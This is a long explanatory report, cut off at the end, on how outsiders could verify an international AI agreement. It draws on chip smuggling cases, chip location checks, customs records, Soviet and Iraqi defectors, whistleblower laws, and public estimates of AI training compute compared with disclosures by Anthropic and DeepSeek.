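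Two unproven cases make up about 90% of the alleged diversions in Epoch AI's list. The larger involves Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of selling $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them to China. The indictment says specifically that servers worth $510 million arrived there in April and May 2025. It also says the front company could not have stored or used the quantity it bought. UNSCOM reasoned the same way about the Iraqi hospitals.

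The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's inspectors catalogued servers holding only about 86,000 at its data centres. Epoch AI counted the difference of 50,000 as an alleged diversion, though its model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

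On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying when he said earlier that Nvidia had no evidence of diversion. He replied that he had believed the statement when he made it.

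Huang also said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed would not let visiting Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He blamed the wider smuggling problem on a "very complicated" supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

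Journalists have found firmer evidence than suspicious sealed boxes, which prove little about their contents, by working backwards from machines in China. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times, traced nearly 400 servers to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. Huang is a former Megaspeed executive. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes how Bloomberg traced one rack of servers there to its maker, Gigabyte.

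Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so 400 of them would contain about 3,200. Even if all of those chips had come through Megaspeed, they would account for only a small part of the 50,000. The discovery makes diversion more likely but doesn't show where the rest of the chips went.

Few smuggling cases have led to a guilty plea. In the plea deal of the company Hao Global, the parties agreed that 1,776 H100s had probably reached China. Singapore arrested three people in 2025 on suspicion of misstating the destination of servers worth $390 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, had only six officers for East, South and Southeast Asia when Grunewald and Fist wrote, and Chinese law limits its investigations in China. The small number of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that smuggling is rare.

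### Asking chips where they are

Grunewald and Fist recommend that chips report their own location. The chip exchanges a message with a trusted server at a known place, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second and has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is inconclusive, since the chip may be far away or on a poor connection. An honest owner can therefore use this method to prove that a chip is where it should be. If an owner cannot prove it, investigators have a reason to look further but no proof of smuggling.

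The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require location checks of some kind. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course meet them, but put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible*, 2026). In November, senators were considering adding the bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill.

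On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. A new head of compliance will report to both chief executive Jensen Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Those chips are a small share of the world's stock, and Nvidia has published no results showing how often the software detects diverted chips.

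Location checks also cannot identify remote users. In his opening statement at the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Epoch AI's smuggling figures leave out such rentals, which American rules generally allowed when Epoch AI made its estimate. The US Commerce Department has since written rules on remote access, and Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia plans to apply them worldwide.

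### Customs records and payments

Wasil and colleagues proposed using customs data and financial intelligence to detect covert AI projects. Investigators would look for shipments or payments that do not fit the businesses behind them.

Customs data have helped trace ordinary chips to Russia. Nikkei Asia used them to find that China shipped more than $570 million of American chips to Russia in 2022, up from $51 million in 2021. American Senate staff found that sales by US chip firms to Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan also rose enormously after Russia invaded Ukraine. Both findings relied on a sudden change that coincided with a known event. The data showed the route the chips took but not who used them.

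The evidence for AI chips is thinner. Grunewald and Fist note that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, after a sharp increase that followed tighter export controls. They doubt that the region needed so many chips, since investors had founded only about 300 AI companies in all of Southeast Asia between 2013 and 2024. This is suggestive, but the number of local start-ups is a poor guide to legitimate demand, because a company can place an order in Singapore for a data centre elsewhere, and data centres serve customers in other countries.

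No published case shows that financial intelligence alone has uncovered a hidden AI cluster, but large payments have sometimes led to closer scrutiny. A broker's $120 million order for about 2,400 H100s was large enough that Nvidia required an inspection. The broker had rented space in a Malaysian data centre, where the chips stayed for some weeks before going on to China. The inspection was a single visit, so it could not show where the chips would be a month later.

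Public purchasing records are another source. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that the records showed Chinese universities on an American blacklist had obtained the chips. A buyer with something to hide would be less likely to leave public records.

Grunewald and Fist propose requiring anyone who transfers more than 100 controlled chips to or between foreign owners to notify the US government within a month. Investigators could then compare each declared transfer with the next, as the nuclear agency's inspectors do with nuclear material, instead of reconstructing the chain of ownership from revenue and newspaper reports.

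### Plan A and the remaining 1.5%

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI development. The two countries would take control of new chips, find the existing ones and move them all to data centres that both sides could inspect. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, summarised it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), which reports that the group estimates investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips.

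Most chips would be easy to find because they sit in very large data centres, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Epoch AI has linked about 78% of capacity to named owners without those records, so a much higher figure is plausible with both governments' help. But customer records only identify the buyer, who may not keep the chips. Nvidia knew that Megaspeed was its customer but could not locate all of Megaspeed's chips. The 98.5% is a forecast, and no government has attempted such a search.

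The plan anticipates cheating, and in one branch of the scenario China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has roughly 200 million. If these are the missing 1.5% of China's chips, China would own about 33 million, or a sixth of the world total. The project would be tiny for 2029 but about as large as everything xAI held at the end of 2025. It would also be smaller than Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had already brought into China, though those chips are probably spread among many buyers.

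According to Alexander, the group calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The agreement would have to achieve its aims within that time. One reader objected that the plan pauses AI development only about a year short of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and asked why a covert project would need ten years to do one year's work. The plan's research transparency rules would also let the project read about almost every new algorithm.

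The group replied that progress depends heavily on computing. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project had. If progress were proportional to computing, the covert project would need 200 years to do the missing year of work. By estimating little more than a decade, the group therefore already assumes that other things, such as published algorithms, make up most of the difference. If they helped more than that, the safe period would be shorter.

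The estimate also assumes that nobody discovers the project once it is under way. The group thinks outsiders would very probably discover a project of this size, but it is less sure of this than of the effect of limited computing, and its members disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan. Alexander adds that chips and algorithms will keep improving. He argues that once a laboratory with ordinary academic equipment can train a dangerous model, no agreement could rely on finding all the chips.

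## What insiders reveal: defectors, hiring and published research

A chip count can suggest that someone has enough hardware for a covert training run, but the people who work on a project know what the hardware is for. Such people gave biological weapons investigators their best information about the Soviet programme, but also their worst information about Iraq's.

### The defectors from Biopreparat

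In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian medical research organisation, as cover for developing and producing biological weapons. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who later visited its sites, wrote in the Verification Yearbook (2002) that by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence suggesting that the Soviet Union had started an offensive programme after 1975. But they lacked information about the programme's nature and scale that was credible enough to get the attention of senior politicians until a defector provided it.

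Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in October 1989 while attending a scientific conference, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), and officials spent several months debriefing him. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a bioweapons effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, with this, and in 1990 he agreed to admit visitors. The public learned of this much later. Raymond Zilinskas, a specialist at the Monterey Institute, notes that a British newspaper first named Pasechnik in 1994.

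Kanatjan Alibekov, better known as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director and knew more about the organisation than Pasechnik did. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he describes his seventeen years there and says that his debriefings gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of Biopreparat's work.

A British and American team had already visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The two governments chose them because Pasechnik had known them well. Long negotiations over the terms gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare explanations. At Obolensk, officials kept the team out of the plague laboratories, claiming a quarantine. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's own former institute, the hosts said that some enclosed milling machines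 were for grinding salt.

Russia admitted the Soviet violation in a joint statement with Britain and the United States in September 1992. British and American officials then visited four Russian sites, in October 1993 and January 1994 according to a minister's answer in the UK Parliament. They found signs of weapons work since 1975 at three of them, including large-scale production in hardened buildings, containment stricter than the current work required, and space for weapons-filling lines.

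Kelly concluded that the visits had confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites they covered and justified confidence in his account of other sites. He conceded that they had produced no "smoking gun", and that the visitors' existing intelligence had influenced how they interpreted what they saw. Much of that intelligence came from Pasechnik, and the visitors had begun with the places he knew best, so the visits were a weaker test of his account than they might seem.

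Other sources supported Pasechnik's account. Another defector from his institute gave the British and American governments further information in 1992. Alibek, who had been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits, confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors. In slides from 2013, Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar at the University of Maryland, cites a memorandum of May 1990 in which a senior Soviet official described the programme to Gorbachev. Leitenberg says that even this internal document contained some disinformation.

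The defectors could still be wrong. Alibek later claimed that the Soviet Union had worked on biological warheads for the SS-18, a long-range missile. Leitenberg points out that Alibek had not mentioned this in his debriefings, and that American intelligence does not believe the weapon existed. Visitors could not check the military side of the programme because Russia never let them into its military laboratories.

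The defectors also came late. When Pasechnik left, the Convention had been in force for more than fourteen years and Biopreparat employed thousands of people. Most of them would have made poor informants. According to Leitenberg's slides, 30 of the 4,200 staff at Vector, the institute at Koltsovo, were cleared to know that the work was offensive. The others were told that it was civilian or defensive. Pasechnik told interviewers that for a long time he had not known his work broke the treaty. *Pravda* had reported that the Convention was in force but had not printed the articles that set out the ban. Igor Domaradski, a leading scientist in the programme, thought that only a novice could have failed to see what the work was for. Even so, an employee who has guessed the purpose of the work can tell an investigator much less than one who has seen the plans.

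### Curveball

Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who defected, invented a story that helped to mislead American analysts about Iraq. From early 2000 he told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories, one of which had been working since 1997. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* describes how Germany's intelligence service controlled him and passed his information to the DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The DIA had distributed almost 100 reports from him by September 2001.

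German officials would not let the Americans question Curveball, saying that he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. One American did meet him, in May 2000. Curveball claimed to have survived an accident that killed several co-workers, and the American wanted to find out whether he had ever been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive, but the American noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

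Nobody took responsibility for checking who he was. The DIA's collectors thought their job was to pass on his reports, and they left analysts to judge them. The analysts asked whether his descriptions were detailed, consistent and technically feasible, and found that they were. These tests could expose a liar who knew little about the subject, but a chemical engineer could have invented a story that passed them.

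Evidence against Curveball accumulated. Satellite images of one site showed a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories took. Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. By early 2001 the Germans described him as out of control and could not always find him. In April 2002 a second foreign service that received his reports told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of what he said was true. That autumn a German official privately warned a CIA division chief that Curveball might be inventing his story, and added that the German service would deny having said so.

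The apparent corroboration was also weak. American estimates cited several sources for the mobile laboratories, but the other three had provided one report each. The CIA and a foreign service had judged one of them a fabricator by May 2002, but analysts started using his report again two months later because the DIA had never withdrawn it. Another recanted in October 2003.

In a December 2002 memorandum, the CIA added, as support, that American contractors had reproduced the laboratory design and found that it worked. In *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*, Steven Aftergood (2006) reported Leitenberg's later finding that nobody had built such a model and that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings. Even a working copy would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible.

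The memorandum followed a heated meeting at which a CIA operations officer argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. A weapons analyst defended him as detailed and accurate, and her view prevailed. Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The Germans did not let American intelligence officers question Curveball directly until March 2004, a year after the invasion, according to a declassified record at the National Archives. Over three days he could not explain the contradictions between his story and what investigators had found in Iraq. The CIA withdrew his reports in May.

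### Access, corroboration and motive

Pasechnik had run one of the institutes he described, and officials questioned him directly for months. Curveball's supporters could show that some of the buildings he named existed and that he had probably been to them, but not that he knew of any weapons work there. The CIA officer who doubted him made this objection at the December meeting, and added that Curveball could have learned some of his other information from published material.

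A defector's claims gain support when someone else can check them and might find them false. Pasechnik's statements pointed to particular rooms in particular institutes, and inspectors went there. Curveball described a route through one site that could also be checked. His description turned out to be wrong, but analysts explained the error away. His hundred reports also couldn't corroborate one another, because they all came from him.

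Motive is less useful for telling good witnesses from bad, because all three men needed a Western government's protection. The timing of Curveball's cooperation was more revealing. The same officer noted that Curveball's information improved while he needed help with resettlement, and that he became less helpful once he had the right to stay.

Some sources work for the other side. Leitenberg describes an American operation that fed false reports about American biological weapons to Soviet intelligence from about 1965, partly through a Soviet officer who was secretly working for the Americans. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the operation spread the false claim that the United States was keeping a secret programme. Leitenberg found no trace of these reports in the Politburo documents available to him, so they may have had no effect. But KGB briefers did tell Biopreparat's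 scientists, without offering evidence, that the Americans were still making such weapons.

Kelly saw a pattern in which Soviet and Iraqi officials denied everything until an important defector gave a credible account, although Iraq had admitted making biological agents before Hussein Kamel defected. In both cases, investigators already had other evidence to check the defector's account against. In 2002, American analysts had little recent evidence from inside Iraq to compare with Curveball's story.

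### The missing fission papers

Outsiders can also learn from what researchers stop publishing. In early 1939, after scientists discovered that uranium atoms could split, the physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues abroad not to publish their results in journals. Much wartime work in the field remained unpublished for years. A 1946 statement called for the release of research that the authorities had withheld during the war (APS News, 2024).

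Georgy Flyorov was a Soviet physicist who helped to discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits by itself. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), in 1942 he searched the journals for work on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that these countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union needed its own.

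His inference was good because the silence was so abrupt. Fission had been the most exciting subject in physics, and scientists in several countries had been competing to publish on it. If they had simply lost interest, they would probably not all have stopped at once. The war had moved many physicists to other work, which could also have explained the silence, but fission was an odd subject for them all to drop.

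The library says that Stalin promptly started a bomb programme in response, but other accounts give Flyorov a smaller part. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. It also says Flyorov had first written to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later led the Soviet project, and received no reply. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, attributes the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943 to pressure from his scientists and to intelligence reports.

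Those reports were older than Flyorov's letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American effort shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, distrusted what his spies sent him, and Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that he suspected a plot to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. He had reason to be careful, as the Curveball affair shows, but the reports were true. The absence of papers was independent evidence for them, because Flyorov had noticed it in journals without help from Beria's spies.

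The lack of published fission papers did not show how far any country had got. The American and German projects had produced the same lack of papers, but the American one was enormous, while the Soviet mission that went to Germany in 1945, with Flyorov among its members, soon found that the German one had not advanced very far. Soviet nuclear research had stalled after the German invasion, and Flyorov was training as an aircraft engineer. A foreign physicist who noticed a lack of Soviet fission papers in 1942 and reasoned as Flyorov did would have inferred a secret bomb project that did not yet exist.

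### Authors, vacancies and staff who move

The leading AI companies routinely publish selectively, so a missing paper means much less than it did in 1942. OpenAI left the model's size and training compute out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition as one reason. When a company withholds these details about a product it sells to the public, its silence about the next one is little reason for suspicion.

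The same report did name the people who had worked on the model. Baker and colleagues counted the names in three such reports to show how many people could reveal a violation:

| Model | Developer | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 712 | 1,254 |

The developers defined a contributor differently, so the table does not show that Gemini needed four times as many people as GPT-4. The OpenAI figures also leave out staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing. Each list probably omits some of the people who built or maintained the data centres or worked for suppliers. The counts are therefore useful as an order of magnitude, hundreds of people, but are a poor guide to the size of any particular training run.

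Job advertisements are another public record. The economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors used almost all the online vacancies in the United States from 2010 onwards to find out which workplaces were adopting AI. Advertisements asking for AI skills grew fastest at workplaces whose tasks suited the technology. The method misses firms that buy AI from a supplier instead of hiring specialists, and firms that recruit through personal contacts. An advertisement also shows only that an employer wants a skill. Thousands of companies now want people who can train models, and most of them will never attempt a training run large enough to matter for a treaty.

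The movements of Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s show how much evidence about hiring can establish. Western governments worried that hostile states would hire them. According to FAS, more than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left after the Soviet Union broke up, many of them for laboratories in the West. Leitenberg reports that Iran tried very hard to recruit at Vector and Obolensk in 1997, after a biotechnology trade fair in Tehran. He counted about ten to twelve identified people who went to Iran, none of them from Biopreparat's four main institutes. Half stayed there, and the rest had short contracts that Russian officials knew about.

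Iran's recruiting was informative because few employers would seek out staff from those institutes. Investigators would have learned almost nothing from the departures alone, since most people who left had ordinary reasons. Leading AI researchers often change employers for money or because they prefer another laboratory's work, so a move by one of them is more like an ordinary departure from Biopreparat than recruitment by Iran.

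### What verification papers propose for AI staff

Several proposals involve asking insiders directly. Wasil and colleagues count employees, contractors and local residents as potential whistleblowers, and suggest offering them legal support, job protection, secure anonymous channels and payment for information that proves correct. They cite as a precedent the American securities regulator's programme, which gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The bank Merrill Lynch agreed in 2016 to pay $415 million to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money, and in 2018 the regulator awarded $83 million to three people who had exposed it.

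The regulator could pay so much because it could fine the bank. A body that enforced an AI treaty would probably be unable to fine a government, so someone else would have to fund the rewards. Informants in a state that punishes disclosure may also care more about safety than money. Scher and Thiergart propose asylum for people who report violations, and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. They rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible and say these would take less than a year to set up, whereas most of the technical methods they examine need years of research.

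Wasil and colleagues recognise that a determined government could stop its employees from contacting anyone, so they suggest regular in-person interviews, where a worker who speaks to inspectors does not stand out. Scher and Thiergart would hold these in neutral places, guarantee the workers' safety, and restrict the questions to compliance. Interviews could also catch workers who did not intend to reveal anything, if they had agreed on a false story but told it inconsistently.

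Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared to inspectors. An engineer might know that a cluster ran for three months but not what the company had declared about it. Seeing the declaration would help the engineer recognise a false one. The proposal addresses part of the problem that Vector's staff would have faced, though it would help little if the engineer had also heard a false account of the work.

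All of these methods assume that large groups find it hard to keep secrets. Biopreparat weakens that assumption, because its employees kept a secret for fourteen years under a government that watched them closely. Baker and colleagues expect a violator to rely on a small group of vetted and monitored people, and say it is unclear how effective the three personnel methods are. They value these methods partly because they would support other verification methods. Tampering with chips or hiding a data centre requires engineers and contractors, any of whom might talk.

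Defectors may also come forward too late. Pasechnik's information was valuable after fourteen years because the Soviet programme was still running. A large training run lasts months, so a defector who described one a few years later could help to show that a state had broken an agreement, but the run would have finished before anyone had the chance to stop it.

### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

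California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, and the largest developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. An electrician or a purchasing manager who noticed an unannounced cluster would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct. The Act does not require developers to announce a training run when they start it, so keeping one quiet would not in itself be illegal.

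The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or once they know that it will. From August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules cover people who report breaches of the Act that they learn about through their work. But the Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not protect someone who exposed a secret government project of that kind.

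### Fewer people to ask

AI models now do some of the work of developing new models, and Baker and colleagues warn that this could reduce the number of people a project needs, and so the number of potential whistleblowers and interviewees. They expect some humans to remain as managers, data centre builders and technicians, and overseers of the models. They also mention the speculative idea of training AI models that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove or skip that training, but would need people to do so, and those people could talk.

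Baker and colleagues make this argument about whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. A fairly direct inference is that hiring would become a weaker sign for the same reason. A developer that expanded its research by running more copies of a model would post fewer vacancies and attract fewer people from rival laboratories, so an outsider counting either would underestimate its growth. But it would need more computing power to run the copies, so its purchases of chips and electricity might make up for some of the lost evidence.

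## How close outsiders have come to estimating real training runs

People who estimate hidden activities rarely learn how far off they were, but those who estimate AI training compute sometimes do, because developers that keep it secret occasionally disclose some of it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed figures that were lower than many outsiders had thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually full figures for one model in 2024, and people have argued ever since about how much those figures leave out.

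### Working out the size of a run

The most direct method multiplies hardware by time:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × duration

At 35% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve 35% of their rated speed in practice, 50,000 H100s would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the developer gave the run only half of those chips for half as long, the total would be about 3.4 × 10²⁵. Purchases and buildings show how many chips a company could have used, but seldom how many it gave to one run. For developers that rent their chips, even the number available is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that its estimates of developers' computing are more tentative than Epoch's usual data.

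Another method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the weights. Many models use only some of their weights for any one token, so the formula counts only the active ones. Anyone can count a model's weights if its developer has published them, but usually only the developer knows how much text the model was trained on.

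Costs can also be converted into compute, but not precisely. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, wrote that Anthropic had told him its Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). If the cost was $40 million, at $4 an hour per H100 chip and 30% utilisation, the run used about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If it was $80 million, at $2 an hour and 50% utilisation, and the run used 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones, the total was 1.4 × 10²⁶, or 13 times as much.

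When a developer releases none of these figures, outsiders instead estimate a model's training compute from how well it performs. Epoch AI has combined test scores with data on training compute to work out how much of the improvement in frontier models came from more compute and how much from better software. An estimate of one model's compute from its scores depends on getting that split right.

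In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI also forecast the size of the largest training run from the money invested in hardware, the computing each dollar buys and the length of the run. It expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan wrote in his article that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, that "in many cases they used considerably less", and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same on social media that day. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

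The statement covers most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, but not the three unreleased internal models that also appear in Kaplan's charts. It gives a ceiling but no figure for any particular model, so nobody can calculate the average error of the public estimates. It removes some candidates from Epoch AI's count but does not refute the forecast, which covers every developer.

On 30 November, just before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as about 100 times below the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That would put leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Kaplan's ceiling. Sacks may be right about some companies' largest models, but not about most of the Claude models released in 2026.

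Vladimir Nesov, the LessWrong user who pointed out the limits of Kaplan's claim, had published his own estimates with his reasoning, so readers can see where one of them went wrong. He had worked partly from Anthropic's prices, which suggest a model's size and therefore how much computing its training took. For the Opus 4 series of Claude models he had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing. After the disclosure he cut this to about 25,000 H100s. He now thinks Anthropic probably used 16-bit numbers, its chips spend more time idle when serving customers than he had assumed, and the models were trained on less text per weight.

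Each of Nesov's assumptions was reasonable, but their errors multiplied. Half as many chips, each counted at half as many operations, gives about a quarter of the original FLOP figure. He was off by a factor of about two for someone looking for the hardware, and about four for a regulator counting operations.

Kaplan says the estimates were too high because better algorithms have contributed more than computing to recent gains in capability. Starting from a company's chips can also lead to overestimates, because many of those chips run experiments or serve customers. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

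The error may be smaller for other developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their data. He acknowledged that Anthropic would lose some competitive advantage by publishing the figures.

### What it means for monitoring

California's law and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models need the strictest oversight. Kaplan argues that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, a view reported most fully in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged regulators to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. Sacks objects that this would burden small developers and favour rich laboratories.

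Lowering a legal threshold is simpler than adjusting a treaty that relies on finding chips. Another LessWrong user, 2001zhaozhao, argued that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so the pause it proposes could not last as long. The user's reasons were that frontier models take less computing than people thought, and that the better algorithms Plan A would make public seem easier to find.

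Nesov answered that everything depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching its successors would take more. Outside estimates of this kind had just proved too high, so his guess about Fable 5 offers limited reassurance.

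Others would look at a company's total computing instead of at single runs. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that, after allowing for growth in research computing, AI itself accounts for less than half of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's AI research, down from an earlier estimate of 80%. Tadepalli takes this as a reason to restrict research computing as a whole. Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing between customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, and that an independent auditor check the figures.

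Their proposal assumes cooperative companies, but the change of emphasis also matters to outsiders. A developer that has to discover its own algorithms needs a lot of hardware for experiments, even if its final run is modest, while one that can copy published algorithms needs much less. Compute thresholds still have some practical advantages. Epoch AI notes that developers roughly settle a model's compute before training and that auditors can check it afterwards, which makes compute useful for choosing which models to examine even if it predicts their abilities poorly.

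### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips

In December 2024 DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released a model called V3. In its technical report, DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed for China after the first American export controls. The H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The tighter controls of October 2023 covered it too. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours and, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, put the cost at $5.576 million. It said this excluded earlier research and experiments.

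A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. Many commentators took the $5.6 million as the whole cost of catching up with American laboratories. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

Some people concluded that DeepSeek must be hiding chips. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said on television that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of export controls. He gave no evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but of several kinds. It thought that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that much of the rest were H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia could then legally sell to China. Its estimate therefore supports a much weaker accusation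 of evading export controls than Wang's does.

Neither contradicts what DeepSeek had published. DeepSeek used the 2,048 chips for one run, and the 50,000 were all the chips it might have had for research, experiments and customers. Much of the public argument treated the two numbers as rival answers to the same question.

V3 has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek said it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula for estimating compute from a model's size gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, 2,048 H800s would need about 53 days for this, and DeepSeek's chip-hours come to 57 days. A fuller calculation along the same lines, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, gives an estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips.

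The match shows that V3 did not need a secret cluster, but DeepSeek itself reported the amount of training text, and a company that wanted to mislead could have kept its numbers consistent. Consistency had also been a poor test of Curveball's story. Outsiders can check the size of the model, however, because DeepSeek published the weights.

### Allegations about banned chips

In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export rules, and was helping China's military and intelligence services. The official published no evidence. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

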